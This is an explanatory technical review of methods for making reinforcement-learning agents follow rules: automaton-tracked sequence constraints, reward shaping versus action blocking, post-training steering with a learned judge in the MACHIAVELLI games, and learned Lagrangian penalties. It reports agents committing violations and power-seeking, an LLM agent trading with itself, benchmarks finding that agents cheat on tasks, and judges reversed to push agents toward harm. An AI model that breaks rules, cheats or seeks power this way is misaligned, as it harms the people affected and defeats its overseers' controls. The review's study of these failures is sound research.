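In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) represent a rule about a sequence of actions as a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads the agent's actions. One of their rules forbids "dithering", which means moving left, right, left, right or right, left, right, left. The automaton tracks how much of the pattern the agent has completed and enters a violation state on the fourth move. The agent's observation at each step includes the automaton's current state.

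Suppose moving right from a certain cell would complete the pattern on one visit in ten. With a penalty of 5 and no information about its earlier moves, the agent learns an average penalty of 0.5 for moving right, which is too small when the move breaks the rule and too large on the other nine visits. If its observation includes the automaton's state, the agent can learn a penalty of 5 when the move would complete the pattern and 0 otherwise. It can also learn to leave the pattern earlier, because the third move loses value if avoiding the fourth would mean giving up a lot of reward.

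An automaton for Byrd's first sequence would have to track whether the trader had bought shares, placed bids and then sold while the bids were open. Cancelling those bids would then be the violation. The second sequence never reaches that point because the trader doesn't sell after buying. But the automaton would also flag an honest trader who sells and then withdraws bids that are no longer needed, since its inputs don't include intent either.

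Quint and colleagues also add a cost for getting close to a violation. For each automaton state, the program estimates the average number of steps until the next violation and calculates

Φ = (1/2)^(expected steps / baseline)

The baseline is the episode length divided by the permitted number of violations, so an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25 violations has a baseline of 40 steps. A state that is 200 steps from a violation on average has a Φ of 0.03, and one that is 4 steps away has a Φ of 0.93. The shaping term lowers the agent's reward when Φ rises and restores it when Φ falls. This gives the agent earlier warning of violations, and because the term is potential-based, it doesn't change which policy is best.

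### What the automaton state did to violations and reward

Quint and colleagues first tested the method on 12 Safety Gym tasks, using a version of PPO that adapts its penalty during training. The table compares agents with and without the automaton state on five of those tasks. Its figures are percentages of unconstrained PPO's results. Training cost covers all of training, and the other columns cover the last 25 episodes.

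| Task | Reward, with / without | Violations, with / without | Training cost, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot pushes a box, easier level | 55 / 69 | 4 / 50 | 6 / 54 |
| Simple robot pushes a box, harder level | 94 / 67 | 17 / 30 | 15 / 26 |
| Car reaches goals, easier level | 83 / 80 | 30 / 48 | 28 / 45 |
| Car pushes a box, harder level | 26 / 3 | 9 / 12 | 12 / 20 |
| Car presses buttons, harder level | 3 / 1 | 15 / 1 | 8 / 8 |

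Adding the automaton state lowered training cost on 11 of the 12 tasks and final violations on 9. Quint and colleagues say it was better overall on six tasks, which is correct if cost means training cost. If safety is judged by final violations, it improved both reward and safety on only four. On the car's harder button task, violations rose sixteenfold, although both agents earned almost no reward.

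These tasks don't test memory, because the only rule is to avoid touching a hazard. The automaton state records how close the nearest hazard is, which the robot's sensors already measure. The improvement therefore comes from presenting that information in a more convenient form.

The experiments with Atari video games do test rules about sequences. One rule forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. Another, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout, is broken if the bat spends three frames in a row more than 10 pixels from the ball without moving towards it. Quint and colleagues enforced the rules either by penalising violations or by blocking them. Blocking checks the agent's preferred action against the automaton and, if that action would cause a violation, tries the next best one until it finds a permitted action.

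| Game and rule | Violations per 100 steps, no rule / penalty / blocking | Reward, no rule / penalty / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repeated moves | 13.6 / 0.45 / 0 | 272 / 297 / 302 |
| Breakout, bat near ball | 13.4 / 6.2 / 0 | 272 / 315 / 218 |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 9.7 / 2.7 / 0 | 2,250 / 1,859 / 1,927 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.6 / 0.08 / 0 | 2,250 / 1,609 / 2,285 |
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 10.9 / 5.4 / 0 | 605 / 599 / 587 |

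The comparison of rewards favours blocking because the blocking results come from the settings with the highest reward, while the penalty results come from those with the fewest violations. The rewards also vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 43 in Breakout and 648 in Seaquest for the agent with no rule.

A rule can raise reward when following it also helps with the task. Quint and colleagues based their Breakout rule, staying near the ball, on how people play. The clearest gain was in a simulated running robot with a rule against dithering joints, where a moderate penalty raised reward from 1,555 to 2,524 and reduced violations from 83 to 62 per episode. The largest penalty reduced violations to 17, but reward fell to 639. With the automaton state but no penalty, the robot still had 81 violations, so it used the information about the rule only when it was penalized for violations.

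Blocking guarantees zero violations only if every situation has at least one permitted action, which was true for all these rules. It also doesn't teach the agent to follow the rule. When Quint and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent with blocking and then removed the blocking, the agent repeated moves 14.6 times per 100 steps, more often than an agent trained without the rule.

### When the rule itself is wrong

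In Breakout, a slightly too strict rule for keeping the bat near the ball raised the reward from 272 to 315 when it was applied as a penalty, because the agent could still break it when that was worthwhile. Blocking actions that broke the rule lowered the reward to 218, and Quint and colleagues concluded that its 10-pixel limit was too tight for blocking.

A ban can also stop harmless actions if its conditions are too broad. Nandi and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 trade in a simulated market. Without controls or a reminder about conduct, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Controls that rejected orders prevented this completely, but the model's completed trades fell by about 15%. Of the 89 rejected orders, only 16 would have traded with the model's own orders. Another 63 broke a limit on how many prices it could quote at once.

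Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, compared blocking with a potential-based reward, using both correct and incorrect advice. They wrote the advice in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always stay in the kitchen". Their program gives a high potential to actions after which the agent is guaranteed to be able to keep following the advice, and a lower potential to all others. For example, a robot told to keep a person in sight gets a lower potential for standing where the person could disappear into a side room, even if the person is still visible.

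| Advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot: stay in the kitchen | Only the kitchen gets dirty. Blocking did well from the start and shaping soon caught up | The corridor gets dirty too. Blocking never found this out, but shaping did |
| Cleaning robot: keep the person in sight | Only the person causes dirt. Blocking did best | The corridor gets dirty too. Blocking made the robot follow the person and miss the corridor |
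| Cart balancing a pole: stay within a range | Both methods greatly improved learning | The stated range is too narrow. Blocking earned less than shaping |
| Grid: move only down or right | Blocking did best | A wall makes the goal unreachable from some cells by these moves. Blocking never reached the maximum reward |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that shaping can't beat blocking when the advice is perfect, but that with imperfect advice, an agent with shaping still finds the optimal policy and learns faster than one without advice. Their theorem supports this for any potential, provided the agent adds the potential back to its learned values before choosing, as in look-ahead advice. In practice, exploration can still keep the agent below the optimum. When the person was the only source of dirt, occasional random moves made the robot lose sight of the person, and neither shaping nor ordinary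 learning reached the best reward.

Jiang and colleagues leave out rules about the order of actions. Their experiments use only advice about things the program can check at each moment, such as whether the robot is in the kitchen. For a rule about order, the potential would also depend on the automaton's state, and the agent would have to observe that state, as it does in Quint and colleagues' method.

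In these experiments, advice is "wrong" if following it earns less task reward. Jiang and colleagues say that the discouraged actions are not unsafe, only not recommended, so an agent that learns to ignore the advice has succeeded. A rule against harm can also reduce task reward, but an agent that learns to ignore that rule has failed. If the robot had to keep the person in sight for their safety, the shaped robot would learn to leave them and clean the corridor, just as the maze agent returns to the forbidden cell under potential-based shaping. The blocked robot would earn less reward because it stayed with the person.

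## Steering an agent after training

Correcting an agent during training means retraining it whenever the rules change. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* instead leaves the trained agent unchanged and corrects its choices. The agent and a learned judge each assign a probability to every available action, and a program chooses an action using a weighted average of the two. The designer can change the rule by swapping the judge, and the strength of the correction by adjusting the weight.

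### Averaging two sets of probabilities

The agent's probabilities are proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's Q-value. The judge is a classifier that estimates the log odds C(a) that an action has a certain attribute, such as killing. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log odds of −2 mean about 12%. The judge's probabilities are proportional to e^(−C(a)), so it favours the actions that look least like killing. The weight α sets its share of the decision:

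π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_judge(a)

In the two-route maze, the agent's Q-values of 7 and 3 give the short route a probability of 98.2%. Suppose the judge favors the other route just as strongly and gives the short route 1.8%. The second row of the table shows a judge that is certain.

| Chance of a violation | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident judge | 98% | 79% | 50% | 21% | 1.8% |
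| Certain judge | 98% | 79% | 49% | 20% | 0% |

When α is below 1, the judge's confidence makes little difference because the agent's own policy still has a weight of 1 − α. Even with a perfect judge, α has to be about 0.99 to push violations below 1%. Griffith and colleagues instead multiply the agent's probability for each action by the judge's, so the agent never takes an action to which the judge gives probability 0.

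Averaging also changes the agent's behavior when no rule is at stake. If a scene offers four harmless choices, and the judge gives each a probability of 25%, an agent that would otherwise always take its best choice now takes it 85% of the time at α = 0.2 and 62.5% of the time at α = 0.5. Its chance of completing a plan of ten such choices is about 20% at α = 0.2 and below 1% at α = 0.5.

A real judge rarely scores two harmless actions equally. If it gives one a 0.25% chance of being a killing and the other a 12% chance, its scores favor the first by 54 to 1, although it rates both as probably innocent. Hendrycks and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they used raw scores without a threshold.

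The agent can't replan around the correction either, so if the judge flags only the second step of the short route, the agent still chooses the first step.

### Results in the MACHIAVELLI games

The tests use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses each action from a list instead of typing commands, as in Jiminy Cricket. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either break his neck or take his water and leave him alive. Labels record thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power-seeking (physical power, economic power, social power and influence over others' well-being) and "disutility", or reducing other characters' well-being.

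The researchers used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games and the ten most common kinds of violation. They trained one agent per game for 50,000 steps, with only the game's points as reward. The classifiers, one for each attribute, were trained on a separate set of games, so their training data included none of the test games' stories.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents with an "artificial conscience", which is policy shaping during training, much as in Jiminy Cricket. A single judge covered immorality, power-seeking and disutility together. An oracle agent used the benchmark's labels to minimise violations.

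| Agent | Points | All violations | All power-seeking | Average over the ten kinds of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unshaped | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 | 164 |
| Shaped in training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 | 109 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 89 |
| Steered, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 68 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 | 34 |

Points are a percentage of those available in each game. The other columns give each agent's total as a percentage of the average for an agent that chooses at random, measured over 1,000 playthroughs. The unshaped agent therefore committed 62% more violations than the random agent's average. A score of 100 matches the violations of an agent that ignores both the rules and the task, so it is not a safe level.

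These scores are based on totals, so an agent that lasts longer in a game can score worse without behaving worse in any single scene. The unshaped agent scores 30% to 97% higher than the random agent on each of the ten kinds of violation. Longer playthroughs could cause an increase across all ten, and so could a reward that favours harm.

### Is steering better than shaping in training?

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* concludes that steering an agent after training produces more ethical behaviour than shaping its reward during training. Steering did lead to fewer total violations, but only slightly (100.1 against 105.7 at α = 0.5), and it reduced task performance much more. The steered agent scored 15.6 points, compared with 27.65 for the agent shaped during training and 29.67 for the unshaped agent. Most designers would probably choose the agent shaped during training.

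On these figures, tossing a coin before each game to decide whether the agent shaped in training or the judge alone (α = 1.0) plays the whole game would do better than mixing the two policies at every choice with α = 0.5. The coin toss would earn 19.8 points on average, with a violation score of 100.2 and a power score of 97.1. That is about 4 more points than α = 0.5, with almost the same violation and power scores. Mixing at every choice seems to lose reward because it keeps interrupting the agent's plans.

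Steering has a clearer advantage when the designer cares about one kind of violation. The 100.1 is the average total for ten steered agents, each of which targets one kind of violation and ignores the other nine. The last column of the table averages the scores for each kind, taking each score from the agent that targets it. In that column, the steered agents score 89 at α = 0.5, compared with 109 for the single agent shaped in training. The power-seeking scores come from four other agents, so no single steered agent achieved all the results in its row.

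The method can handle several rules at once by averaging their judges, but each judge then has less influence. With ten judges and two possible actions, one judge might give the first action 0% because it classifies it as a killing, while the other nine give each action 50%. The average for the first action is still 45%. At α = 0.5, the maze agent would then take the forbidden route 72% of the time, compared with 49% if the first judge were used alone.

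The researchers steered the agent on two kinds of violation at a time, chosen from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm. Minimising both gave an average of 14.1 points and a violation score of 96.8. They did not report an agent that minimises all ten kinds.

### Steering towards violations

The researchers also reversed the judge's preferences so that it favoured harmful actions, to show that a designer can undo earlier training if its aims turn out to be wrong. With α at 0.8, this raised the deception score of the agent shaped in training from 98 to 162, above the unshaped agent's 142, and its killing score from 102 to 163. Anyone who controls the judge's sign and weight can therefore remove much of the benefit of earlier shaping without retraining the agent.

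Reversing the judge for the unshaped agent had a less expected result:

| Measure | Unshaped | α = 0.2, against violations | α = 0.2, towards violations | α = 0.8, against violations | α = 0.8, towards violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| All violations | 162.1 | 106.0 | 107.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 |
| Deception | 141.8 | 92.5 | 111.5 | 70.6 | 158.8 |
| Killing | 162.2 | 104.0 | 117.0 | 74.1 | 144.4 |
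| Physical harm | 180.5 | 103.9 | 119.7 | 75.5 | 145.9 |
| Unfairness | 171.7 | 116.3 | 111.8 | 103.1 | 101.6 |

At α = 0.2, steering towards violations lowered the total by 54, almost as much as steering against them did (56). Even at α = 0.8, agents steered towards killing did so less often than the unshaped agent. The paper describes the reversed effect on the unshaped agent as a "less pronounced" increase and suggests that the agent was already close to the maximum, but most of the scores in its tables went down.

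The most likely explanation is that any interference makes the agent play more like a random one, so it no longer carries out the plans that earned it points or commits the extra violations that came with them. Agents steered towards violations had totals of about 109 to 110 between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6. This suggests that around 52 of the 62 points by which steering at α = 0.5 lowered the total did not depend on the judge's output. A control that mixed the agent's choices with random ones would have measured this directly.

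The judge's output matters for the attribute it targets. At α = 0.8, the deception score was 71 or 159, depending on the direction of steering. For unfairness, however, the direction made no useful difference, which suggests that this judge could hardly distinguish fair choices from unfair ones.

### Why some attributes are harder to steer

With the judge in full control, scores ranged from 47 for intending harm to 96 for disutility, with killing at 50 and unfairness at 90. The oracle's scores for the ten kinds of violation ranged from 16 to 44, so even perfect labels did not prevent every violation. In some scenes every option involves a violation, and some achievements require one.

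Individual scores are also noisy. As α rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the killing score went from 104 to 90, back up to 101, and then to 99, 74 and 50. Random variation of about 10 points would exceed the 5.6-point difference in total violations between α = 0.5 and shaping in training. The paper also gives the physical harm score at α = 1.0 as 62 in its main table but 91 in its table of significance tests.

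Reducing one kind of violation affects others. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to fall together, partly because the benchmark also labels every killing as physical harm. Killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying. The researchers suggest this is because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. A designer who steers against killing alone may therefore get an agent that lies more.

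Rare attributes are hard to classify. Precision is the share of flagged choices that really have the attribute, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. The paper's appendix reports recall R and the F1 score F, which combines the two, so precision follows from

P = F R / (2R − F)

For trespassing, R is 0.966 and F is 0.134, so precision is 0.129 / 1.798 = 0.072. About 13 of every 14 choices that the classifier flags as trespassing are not trespassing.

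| Attribute | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 0.613 | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 0.435 | 29% |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 0.203 | 11% |
| Trespassing | 93.5% | 96.6% | 0.134 | 7% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 0.117 | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 0.026 | 1.3% |

Accuracy can be high despite such low precision because violations are so rare. The appendix lists nearly 100 positive examples of trespassing and almost 20,000 negative ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. At 7.2% precision, a classifier that catches 97 of 100 trespasses also flags about 1,250 innocent choices, but it is still right about 94% of the time.

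These errors do less damage in steering than one would expect from the precision figures, because the judge's probabilities depend only on how the choices in one scene compare with each other. If the classifier overestimates the log odds of every choice in a scene by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. It therefore only has to rank the choice to kill above its alternatives, which may be why the killing score fell to 50 despite a precision of 11%.

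False alarms would do more harm if the penalty were part of the reward. In the maze, such a penalty can make the agent take the clean route only if the classifier's detection rate is more than five times its false-alarm rate. The trespassing classifier meets this threshold with a ratio of about 15, but the unfairness classifier's ratio is only about 2.

The paper argues that false positives pose less risk because they make the agent more cautious. This is true of violations, but false positives can still lower the agent's score.

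### How the choice of games affects the trade-off

MACHIAVELLI tests agents on 30 games, chosen because agents trained for reward behaved badly in them. A reader who tried to reproduce the original results objected to this selection in an online forum. The reader inferred that agents had been trained on all 134 games and that the paper reported only the games where reward conflicted with ethics. If so, the results are weak evidence of how often the two conflict in the other 104.

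*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* narrowed the selection further by dropping two games with more than 2,000 scenes, to save training time, and any game that lacked one of the ten violations. From the rest, it took the games in which those violations were most prominent. This selection is reasonable for testing a correction, because a judge of stealing can't be tested on a game without stealing. But it also means the unshaped agent's 62% excess over random choice is not an estimate for text games in general or for other tasks. In games where points and harm are unrelated, a reward-trained agent would have fewer extra violations to correct, and avoiding them should sacrifice fewer points.

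The objection is weaker against the comparison between methods, because all the agents played the same ten games. Chance in the original selection cannot explain the whole conflict either, because new agents trained on these games also committed more violations than the random agent.

Even within the ten games, the conflict may be concentrated in a few. The unshaped agent's trespassing score averages 197 across games, with a standard deviation of 325. Scores of 89 in nine games and 1,170 in the other would produce the same figures, and the agent would then trespass less than the random agent in nearly all the games. The standard deviation is also larger than the average for killing, physical harm and several other attributes. With only ten games, the reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and the pursuit of money were not statistically significant.

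### Shaping and steering on small and large networks

Three of the paper's four researchers later used a different task to compare reward shaping during training with steering after training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. The reward is at most 0 and falls when an attacker takes over machines or disrupts operations, or when the defender takes a machine offline to restore it. The reward does not account for certain critical servers, which stand in for the omitted rule.

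Shaping added a bonus of up to 3 during training for each action that protected those servers. Steering averaged a finished agent's probabilities with those of a policy that scores actions by how well they protect the servers. Another version of steering adapted α, setting it to 1 while a critical server was under attack and to 0 otherwise.

The table shows the agents that had to keep all the critical servers available against an attacker targeting them. "Damage" is a weighted score for successful attacks on those servers, and lower is better.

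| Agent | Reward, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Reward, 61 machines | Damage, 61 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| No correction | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Bonus of 3 in training | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | −1,947 | 0.15 | −17,833 | 0.14 |
| Steered, α = 1.0 | −5,492 | 0.09 | −47,764 | 0.08 |
| Steered, adaptive α | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |

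On the small network, agents shaped during training had less damage and a better reward than every steered agent. On the large network, shaping did not protect the servers at all. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too weak as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. They did not test a bonus above 3, so a larger one might have worked.

Steering still protected the servers on the large network, but at α = 0.5 the steered agent's penalties were more than seven times those of the uncorrected agent. All the steered agents on that network lost more reward than an agent that only watched the attack.

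Mujtaba and colleagues base their claim that training-time shaping "collapses" largely on an alignment score, the share of steps on which the agent takes an approved action. This measure favours steering, because the steering policy is built to choose those actions. Steering scores 1.00 at α = 1.0 and about 0.5 at α = 0.5, regardless of what happens to the servers. When the aim was confidentiality on the large network, the agent shaped in training had an alignment score of only 0.06, but its damage was 0.35, close to the 0.31 for steering at α = 0.5, and its reward was slightly better.

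A fixed α interferes even when no rule is at stake, and the adaptive version addresses this. When the attacker on the small network ignored the critical servers, the adaptive agent's reward was −724, close to the uncorrected agent's −729. The reward was −817 with a fixed α of 0.5 and −955 for the agent shaped in training.

However, this version responds only one step after an attack on a critical server has succeeded. A defender can often restore a server, but a character killed in a MACHIAVELLI game stays dead. For rules against irreversible harm, the switch would have to depend on a prediction, and prediction errors would matter again. Mujtaba and colleagues propose acting on early signs of an attack but have not yet tested this.

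Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, multiply a trained agent's action probabilities by a factor instead of averaging. The factor depends on how much each action would improve fairness between several groups, and they derive it from an objective with a KL penalty for departing from the original agent. If such a factor divided the odds of the maze agent taking the short route by e¹⁰, the chance of a violation would fall from 98% to about 0.25%. Averaging achieves this only with α above 0.99.

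Fairness over a whole episode also depends on what each group has received so far. The network that scores the actions therefore takes the running totals as input, for the same reason that Quint and colleagues give their agent the state of the rule. Siddique and colleagues report large gains in fairness with competitive task reward. Their method needs the environment to report each group's reward separately, so it would miss any violation that isn't measured.

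### Language-model agents

The evidence for steering by averaging comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning on one environment. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* also claims better behaviour than general-purpose language-model agents, but it compares its method only with LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. LLaMA earned 12.8 points, barely more than random choice, with a violation score of 103.6. When the prompt told it to behave morally, it earned 12.4 points and its violation score fell to 97.0, lower than the steered agents' average at α = 0.5. It was not trained to play the games, while each reinforcement learning agent trained for 50,000 steps. The comparison is weak evidence about current models, which Phan and colleagues found to be much better at text adventures.

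Current models still break rules while doing tasks. *CheatBench* (2026) tests agents for dishonest work in ten categories of task and concludes that they often cheat. The results depend on how the task is worded, which tools the agent may use and how the grader behaves. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) uses 847 rules, drawn from sources such as EU data-protection law and security standards, to test the conflict between success and compliance. It runs more than 20,000 test cases for each model configuration. These benchmarks could measure whether steering helps such agents.

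Applying the method to language-model agents would take some extra work, because a model that writes code or sends messages has no list of available actions like the one in a MACHIAVELLI game. A program would have to get several candidate actions from the model, estimate how likely the model is to choose each one and have the judge score them all. If every candidate broke the rule, no value of α would help. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites the averaging method as one that needs no access to a model's internal workings, but steers its own language-model agents through personality traits.

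## Fixed penalties, learned penalties and violation limits

For most of the corrections described so far, a designer has to set the strength by hand, for example by choosing a penalty weight or the judge's share of a decision. It may be easier to state how many violations are acceptable and let the training program find the penalty.

### Reward under a limit

If J_R is a policy's expected return, J_C its expected total cost and d the limit, a constrained Markov decision process sets this problem:

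maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

If each violation costs 1, J_C is the expected number of violations per episode. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

The agent chooses the policy π to maximize L, while the training program chooses the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so the program keeps raising λ until the policy stays within the limit.

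For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises J_R − λJ_C, the return with λ subtracted for each violation. A fixed penalty is therefore a Lagrangian whose multiplier the designer has guessed in advance. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) extends this link to other kinds of constraint, such as bounds on how often the agent visits a state. Each constraint corresponds to a change in the reward that the training algorithm can learn.

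In the two-route maze, an agent that takes the short route with probability p has an expected return of 3 + 4p and p expected violations. If expected violations are limited to 0.25, the best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 4. With a fixed penalty λ per violation, the expected return becomes 3 + (4 − λ)p. The agent then always takes the short route if λ is below 4 and never takes it if λ is above 4. At λ = 4, every value of p gives a return of 3, so no fixed penalty makes the agent prefer p = 0.25.

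This problem arises where the reward-violation frontier, the highest return available at each level of violations, is straight. In the maze, it is a straight line from a return of 3 with no violations to a return of 7 with one. Fixed penalties work well where the frontier bends. If the maze had a third route with a return of 5 and a 25% chance of a violation, the frontier would bend at that route, and any fixed penalty between 2.7 and 8 would make the agent take it.

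### Learning the multiplier

Tessler and colleagues learn λ during training. Their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward r and the cost c of each step.
2. Replace each reward with r − λc.
3. Update a value network, called the critic, to predict the sum of these penalised rewards.
4. Change the policy in the direction that the critic predicts will increase this sum.
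5. Add η(J_C − d) to λ, where η is a small learning rate, and reset λ to 0 if it becomes negative.

The critic learns fastest and λ slowest, so the policy has time to respond to each penalty before it changes. Some limits, such as one on a robot's average torque, are not discounted sums that a critic can learn step by step. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the agent on a discounted sum of the per-step costs and use the real constraint only to adjust λ.

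RCPO provably converges to a policy within the limit if the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule and any policy at a local minimum of the discounted cost also meets the real limit. The proof doesn't show that the final policy is the best one within the limit, and it doesn't rule out violations during training.

The maze shows how these violations arise. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.6, and the agent always takes the better route under the current penalty. A round on the short route raises λ by 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and a round on the clean route lowers it by 0.15. The agent breaks the rule in each of the first nine rounds, until λ reaches 4.05. After that, λ cycles through 3.90, 4.35, 4.20 and 4.05, and the agent takes the short route in one round out of every four. Each cycle averages 0.25 violations and a return of 4, but no single round has 0.25 violations, and the final policy depends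 on when training stops. A learning rate of 0.06 would make the swings in λ smaller but extend the first run of violations to 89 rounds.

A real policy changes gradually, which causes a further delay. λ keeps rising while the agent is still over the limit, and by the time the agent responds, λ may be higher than necessary. The agent then becomes too cautious until λ falls again.

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque, which stands in for wear on the motors. They compared it with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives torque, then reward:

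| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 32.8% / 17 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker | 24.6% / 3,364 | 13.6% / 824 | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,611 | 15.7% / 866 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 24.3% / 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 13.9% / −0.4 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

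A weight of 0.1 made the half-cheetah useless but left the swimmer and the humanoid over the limit, so a weight that suits one robot can fail on another. The learned weight brought all six robots below or close to 25%, with three slightly above it. However, the comparison puts fixed penalties at a disadvantage because it included no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, and one in that range might have suited the half-cheetah.

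### Fifty fixed penalties on a motorway

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) searched more thoroughly in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*. Their agent chooses lanes for a car on a simulated motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles, and its reward depends on how close the car is to its desired speed. The agent must keep right when there is a gap of at least 10 seconds and change lanes no more than twice in 10 seconds. A separate check blocks dangerous lane changes.

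Fifty random settings of the penalty weights, each averaged over ten training runs, produced either fast driving with many violations or slow driving with few. The same happened with 50 settings of a second method, which adds the penalties to the error that the Q-network learns to reduce.

The weights may not be the only cause. The shaped reward penalised every lane change, including those the rules allow, and penalised the car for each lane it was from the rightmost one, even in heavy traffic. Those penalties don't match the rules, so a good weight may not exist. The second method penalised breaches of the actual rules. Kalweit and colleagues describe it as Lagrangian, but its weights were also fixed during training, so the search provides little evidence about learned multipliers.

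Their own method removes forbidden actions from the maximum in the Q-learning update. In the maze, an agent that has taken the first step of the short route can only go back, so that step is worth −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, less than the clean route's 3. Filtering the agent's actions only after training leaves that value at 7, as policy shaping did. In an example from Kalweit and colleagues, unconstrained learning gives a return of 3 by an unsafe path. Filtering after training gives 1, and the constrained update gives 2, the best safe return.

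On the motorway, the constrained agent was the only one to follow all the rules at every step, and it also drove fast. The agent whose actions were filtered after training never left its initial lane. This approach requires a program that can recognise forbidden actions before the agent takes them, whereas learning a penalty only requires counting violations afterwards.

### Correcting before the multiplier catches up

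Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the delay by adding a temporary term to the multiplier whenever the agent exceeds its limit:

λ + κ (J_C − d) / slope²

The slope is how quickly the expected cost changes with the policy's parameters, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The extra term disappears once the agent is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

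Suppose the maze agent takes the short route with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. The slope of p with respect to θ is then p(1 − p). With κ at 0.3 and a limit of 0.25, the extra term is about 570 at p = 0.98, where p barely changes with θ, but only 1.2 at p = 0.5. A plain multiplier doesn't adjust for this difference, so it can be too weak at p = 0.98 and overshoot at p = 0.5. Belouadah and colleagues cap and smooth the correction to keep it stable.

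They tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. The comparison here is with PPO using an ordinary learned multiplier:

| Task | CSPO, reward / cost | PPO with learned multiplier, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 |
| Half-cheetah running | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 |
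| Car reaching goals | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 |
| Simple robot reaching goals | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO's exceeded it on four, usually by a small amount. CSPO's gains in reward are less certain, since the confidence intervals overlap on every task except the hopper. On the half-cheetah, at least four other methods achieved higher rewards than CSPO while staying within the limit, including FOCOPS with 2,871.

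Belouadah and colleagues also measured how quickly the agent returned to its limit after exceeding it. The humanoid needed 2.3 rounds of training where the slope was gentle and 6.2 where it was steep, because CSPO is designed to make smaller corrections on steep slopes. They set the strength, κ, to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so a designer still has to choose it. A version that sets κ from the size of the current violation is meant to remove this choice.

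Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start the correction before the agent reaches the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, subtracts a penalty that depends on x, the expected cost minus the limit:

- ηx if x is 0 or more
- ηb(e^(x/b) − 1) if x is below 0

Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it works as a bonus for staying there. The bonus levels off at ηb, which is meant to stop the agent from giving up the task to become even safer.

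Hazra and colleagues state that this has the same solution as the constrained problem whenever η is at least the correct multiplier. The maze is a counterexample. Its correct multiplier is 4, but with η at 5 and b at 0.5, the agent does best by taking the short route only 14% of the time, which gives a return of 3.55 instead of the 4 that the limit allows. With η at 10, it never takes the short route. The proof fails just below the limit, where the bonus for reducing cost further can exceed the reward the agent gives up. IP3O therefore builds in a safety margin that grows with η.

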